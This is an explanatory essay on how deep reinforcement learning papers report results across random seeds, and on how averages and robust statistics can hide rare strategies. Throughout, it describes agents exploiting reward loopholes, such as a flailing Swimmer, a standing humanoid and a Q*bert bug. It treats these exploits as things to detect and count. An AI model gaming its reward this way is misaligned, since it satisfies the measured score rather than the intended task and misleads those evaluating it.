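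*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often such false alarms happen. It first compared two "algorithms" on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both were the same DDPG code. It then repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one DDPG version. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, did so slightly more than 5% of the time.

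Small samples also hide real differences. When Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG with five runs each, they calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they saw. With ten runs each, the chance fell to 19%. They recommended Welch's test with a stricter significance threshold, at least 20 runs in a pilot study, and more runs in the main study than the sample-size calculation indicates.

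The histogram of scores from Colas and colleagues' 42 runs seemed to have two peaks. They mention this as a possible reason for the t-test's errors, because the test assumes a single bell-shaped distribution. Two peaks could also mean that some seeds learned one way of running and the rest learned another, but someone would have to watch agents from each peak to find out. Their introduction also cites the study whose 100 seeds produced odd gaits, but only as an example of a large number of seeds.

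### The Swimmer that did not swim

Henderson and colleagues came closest to asking researchers to report strategies as well as scores. They trained four algorithms on several simulated bodies, with five seeds each. One of the bodies was the Swimmer, which is jointed and moves through a fluid. An agent can get stuck curling up and flailing, which earns a return of about 130 without proper swimming. The learning curve rises as if training had succeeded, and only a video of the policy shows the problem. Henderson and colleagues concluded that researchers should show the learned policy in action as well as its returns.

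Their own results show how misleading a return of 130 can be. The average returns on the Swimmer were 31 for DDPG, 50 for ACKTR, 107 for PPO and 214 for TRPO. An algorithm whose runs all flailed would rank second if added to these four. Even TRPO's average could come from either five competent swimmers or three flailing agents at 130 and two good swimmers at 340. Henderson and colleagues don't report how many of the runs flailed.

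They describe a similar problem with Hopper, which earns a bonus for every step it stays up. An agent can collect roughly 1,000 points by surviving the full 1,000 steps without hopping far, and they found that DDPG did this. The same kind of loophole let a simulated humanoid collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still.

But the recommendations at the end of the paper leave out the advice to show behaviour. They cover many seeds, properly tuned baselines, significance tests and full details of the hyperparameters, code and evaluation. A researcher could follow all of them and still publish a flailing Swimmer as a success.

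### Robust averages for a few runs

In 2021, most teams still trained between three and ten runs per task, because more would have taken too much computing. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for statistics that remain reliable with so few runs.

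One study used the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits an agent to two to three hours of practice on each of 26 games. It trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes, for a total of 13,000 policies and 1.3 million test games. It then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each 100 to see what a team with fewer runs would have reported. The published medians were often far from the typical result. Estimating a median reliably would have taken 50 to 100 runs.

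Agarwal and colleagues recommended three changes. Researchers should report an interval around every average. They should use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. And they should plot a performance profile, which shows the share of runs that scored above each possible threshold. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, the profile at a threshold $\tau$ is

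$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues count it as an advantage that one extreme run can change the profile by at most $1/(MN)$. With ten runs on each of 26 games, that is about 0.4 percentage points.

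They also asked researchers to publish the results of every run, which would help a reader find a run that stands out. They didn't ask researchers to show the learned behaviour, and a table of scores doesn't show what the agent did.

### Ten runs, one exploit

To see how an exploit affects these statistics, suppose that a team trains ten agents on one game. Nine play normally and score 10,000 points each. The tenth finds a bug and scores 260,000.

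The mean is 35,000, a score that no agent achieved. Ten agents that all scored 35,000 would give the same mean, so a reader can't tell from it that only one run was unusual. The median and the interquartile mean are both 10,000, which is accurate for the typical run but doesn't show that one run found a bug.

If the tenth agent's bug were instead worth only as much as normal play, that agent would also score 10,000, and no statistic based on scores would show the exploit.

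| Statistic | All ten play normally | One exploit worth 260,000 | One exploit worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10,000 | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Median | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Interquartile mean | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 75,000 | 0 |
| Runs above 20,000 points | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Runs that use the exploit | 0% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, the standard deviation is a sign that something is odd, and the fifth row, which is one point on a performance profile, gives the correct frequency. So a profile for a single game can show how often runs find a high-scoring exploit, as long as the reader knows that the high scores come from it. In the last column, only someone who looked at the behaviour could fill in the final row.

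Intervals can also give a hint. A 95% bootstrap interval for the mean in the middle column extends from 10,000 to 85,000. For the interquartile mean, the interval depends on rounding, because a quarter of ten runs is 2.5. If the software drops the two lowest and two highest runs, the interval reaches about 51,700. If it drops three of each, both bounds are 10,000.

A robust average across games can hide even an exploit that every run finds. In a benchmark of 26 games with ten runs each, for example, the interquartile mean discards the top 65 of the 260 scores. If all ten runs on one game used a bug and got very high scores, all ten could be among those 65.

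### Looking at the outliers

Patterson and colleagues object to the interquartile mean for a similar reason, though their examples are failures and not exploits. They trained DQN on several small tasks and found rare but disastrous failures in almost every task. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the episode ended. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. They argue that dropping these agents from the average would only hide the algorithm's faults.

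These descriptions are the same kind of evidence as the Swimmer video, because somebody examined the agents with strange scores. Patterson and colleagues also tell researchers not to delete or replace runs in which training breaks down, and suggest a possible cause: "Maybe the agent learned so well it broke the environment." Cartwheeling agents on HalfCheetah did this when they overflowed the simulator.

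Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The most common return was about −450, a smaller group got about −250, and the mean was about −425. If every agent were in one of the two groups, the better group would contain about one in eight agents. Patterson and colleagues use the example to show that a mean may not describe a typical agent. They don't explain what the better group did differently.

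They advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that 30 may be too few if a small share of runs behaves very differently. They suggest plotting individual runs and reporting a tolerance interval, a range that contains a chosen share of all the agents an algorithm would produce, with a stated confidence. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks toward zero width as a team adds runs, but a tolerance interval doesn't, because it describes the spread between agents. If the interval runs from the lowest to the highest observed score, a team needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that it covers 90% of agents. Such an interval can still leave out a strategy that fewer than 10% of runs find.

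One of Patterson and colleagues' key points is that agents' behaviour can differ greatly between seeds. To report this, they recommend standard deviations or tolerance intervals, which both measure performance. They looked at behaviour themselves, but their lists of advice don't include showing or counting it.

They also re-examined a well-known HalfCheetah comparison that had used five runs per algorithm. With 30 runs, the leading algorithm's scores varied more than in the original. Their results were closest to the published ones when they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds, though this doesn't prove that the original team did the same.

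### The latest work

Researchers now often use the statistics that Agarwal and colleagues proposed. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots an interquartile mean that drops the top and bottom quarters of runs separately at every point in training. A run that found an exploit halfway through would drop out of the average just as its score jumped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified versions of Atari games, uses the interquartile mean because outliers make the typical agent look better than it is. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs each method with 30 seeds per environment and plots the median and the middle half of the runs. In the example with ten runs, the median and the entire middle half would be 10,000.

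The number of seeds is also still a live question. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage in which developers refine an already trained model, gives the standard calculation. To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two methods whose scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

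runs for an 80% chance of a significant result. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a gain of five percentage points needs 16 runs per method, and a gain of two points needs 99. A team that followed this advice for the smaller gain would train 198 policies, which is more than enough to count strategies, but the calculation uses only one number from each.

Some recent papers do look at individual runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs each method with 50 seeds and plots the final return of every one, because a mean can hide seeds that reach different outcomes. In a simulated gene therapy task, the agent has to complete a sequence of modifications. For one version of the algorithm, 16 of the 50 seeds completed it in at most 15% of episodes at the end of training. This counts runs by their behaviour, and gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 47% for the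 share of such runs. Other studies could turn an episode frequency into a run frequency in the same way, by choosing a threshold and counting the runs on each side of it.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which language models help to evolve new learning algorithms. Most of its results use three seeds, but the paper lists the return for each seed and explains how the individual returns change the interpretation. On Lunar Lander, one of the three runs of the ordinary algorithm crashed, while all three runs of the evolved one landed. The paper treats this, more than the change in the average, as the real improvement. On Mountain Car, a run either solves the task or fails with a return of −200, so the evolved algorithm was run with ten seeds instead of three. Eight runs solved the task and two failed. Three runs picked at random from those ten would include no failure about 47% of the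 time.

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to look at strategies, because policies from different seeds can behave very differently and some work better on a real robot, according to *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In a peg-insertion task, some simulated robots learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This works in simulation but needs timing that real hardware may not manage. The team trained several seeds and kept the policy that succeeded most often when random noise disturbed its actions. This filters out fragile strategies without anyone having to define them. In describing the selection, the paper mentions that "certain policies" learned the drop but doesn't give the number.

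*Why2Speak* directly measures how much a policy's behaviour changes when researchers disturb a particular input or step. Every run differed significantly from its own controls, but one run's effect had the opposite sign from the others. The three runs with one training objective spanned 0.18, about three times the gap between the averages for the two objectives. Measuring behaviour therefore doesn't remove the need for many seeds, and a significant result in one run is weak evidence of what the next run will do.

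Later researchers followed the advice about the Swimmer in some experiments, but it did not become a standard recommendation, unlike using more seeds and reporting interquartile means.

### Why scores were the default

The simplest explanation is that these researchers wanted to know which algorithm is better. Colas and colleagues make this especially clear when they discuss the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had used. The test checks whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution, so it can detect that one algorithm's runs fall into two groups and another's into one, even if the averages are equal. Colas and colleagues reject it for comparing algorithms because it can't show which one is better. That is a good reason if the goal is a ranking, but a test for differences between strategies would need this sensitivity to the shape of the distribution.

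The wish to rank algorithms doesn't fully explain why researchers compared scores. Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers should mostly stop ranking algorithms and try to understand them, yet they also summarise runs by return.

Scores are also easy to combine across tasks. Agarwal and colleagues rescale each game's scores so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1, which lets them put 26 games in one plot. There is no such scale for comparing a flailing Swimmer with a frozen round of Q\*bert. This helps to explain the 2021 statistics but not the earlier work by Islam and colleagues and Colas and colleagues, which compared returns within one task at a time. But researchers could also average the share of runs that find a known exploit, since it is already between 0 and 1 on every task.

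The work needed to recognise a strategy is probably a bigger obstacle. Someone has to write a separate detector for each behaviour in each task. For the Swimmer, that means deciding how much bending counts as swimming. Nobody watches every video instead, because one minute for each of the 13,000 Atari policies would take about 217 hours. But on a single task, a researcher could watch one minute from each of 100 runs in under two hours, which is little work compared with training them. Viewing time therefore doesn't explain why so few researchers watch a sample.

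If the lack of a detector is the main obstacle, researchers should be more willing to count outcomes when the task has an obvious event to look for. The two recent papers fit this prediction, though two papers are only weak evidence. They report landing, crashing, solving Mountain Car and completing a sequence by seed, and all of these are easy to detect.

Publishing incentives also favour scores. Islam and colleagues found that a widely used software package included code for searching for the best seed. Agarwal and colleagues note that more rigour usually means more modest claims, so researchers need a reason to adopt it. They suggest that conferences and reviewers could require it, and one conference already had a question about error bars on its checklist. Patterson and colleagues complain that reviewers use benchmark results to decide which new algorithms to accept. These incentives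 explain why ordinary papers reported returns, but they are a less convincing explanation for the researchers who criticised these habits. Those researchers may still have preferred scores because a better average is easier to fit into an existing results table than a description of what 30 agents did.

### Counting successes in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation have long counted how many runs reach a target. This count is closer to a run frequency than an average score is.

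John Koza, who popularised genetic programming in the early 1990s, used the cumulative probability of success, $P(M,i)$, which is the share of runs with a population of $M$ programs that have solved the problem by generation $i$. If the problem is finding a particular exploit, $P(M,i)$ is the exploit's run frequency for a training budget of $i$ generations. Plotting it against $i$ also shows when runs discovered the exploit.

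Koza then asked how many independent runs a researcher would need to have a probability $z$, usually 99%, of at least one success:

$$R = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-z)}{\ln(1-P(M,i))} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Each run evaluates $M$ programs in every generation, including the starting one, so $R$ runs up to generation $i$ take $M(i+1)R$ evaluations. Koza's "computational effort" is the smallest value of this total over all generations. If one run in ten succeeds by generation 50 with 500 programs, $R$ is 44 and the total is 1,122,000 evaluations.

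This measure keeps information about rarity that a mean loses, but it is very uncertain when the sample is small. If one of ten runs succeeds, the 95% interval for the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is 8 to about 1,800.

COCO, a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, uses the expected running time. Its test problems are mathematical functions with a known minimum, and a run succeeds if it gets within a chosen distance of that minimum. The expected running time is

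$$\text{ERT} = \frac{\text{evaluations used by all runs before success or stopping}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

The expected running time estimates how long an algorithm would take if a researcher restarted it after every failure until it succeeded. It divides the total time of all runs, including the failed ones, by the number of successes, so it is long when successes are rare.

Expected running time would separate normal play from the exploit among the ten game-playing agents. Suppose each run can train for ten hours, every agent reaches 10,000 points after two hours, and only the agent that exploits the bug passes 200,000, after six hours. The expected running time is then two hours for a target of 10,000 and $(6 + 9 \times 10)/1$, or 96 hours, for a target of 200,000. COCO evaluates many targets for each problem, and a large jump in running time between two of them would suggest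 that only a few runs found a way to reach the higher one.

Both measures, however, depend on a target score that someone has to choose. With a target of 10,000 points, the run with the exploit counts as an ordinary success. With a target of 100 on the Swimmer, every flailing agent succeeds. The evolved programs that fooled the aircraft brake simulator would have counted as quick and complete successes, because their scores were nearly perfect. If an exploit earns the same score as ordinary play, no target can separate the two.

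Once researchers know about an exploit, they can define success as using it instead of reaching a target score. In Q\*bert, for example, a run could count as successful if the score rises while the agent stays on the same pyramid. Koza's probability then gives the fraction of runs that find the exploit, and the expected running time gives the average computation needed to find it once. But a team can do this only for a strategy that somebody has already noticed and described, so neither measure would have revealed box surfing to researchers who did not know that agents could ride on boxes.

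The runs in which someone first notices a strategy are not a fair sample for estimating how often it occurs, as with the Q\*bert bug. Patterson and colleagues describe a remedy for a similar problem with hyperparameters, in which researchers choose the best settings from one batch of runs and then measure them with new seeds. A team could likewise watch one batch to write a detector for the strategy, then train a new batch and count how many runs trigger it.
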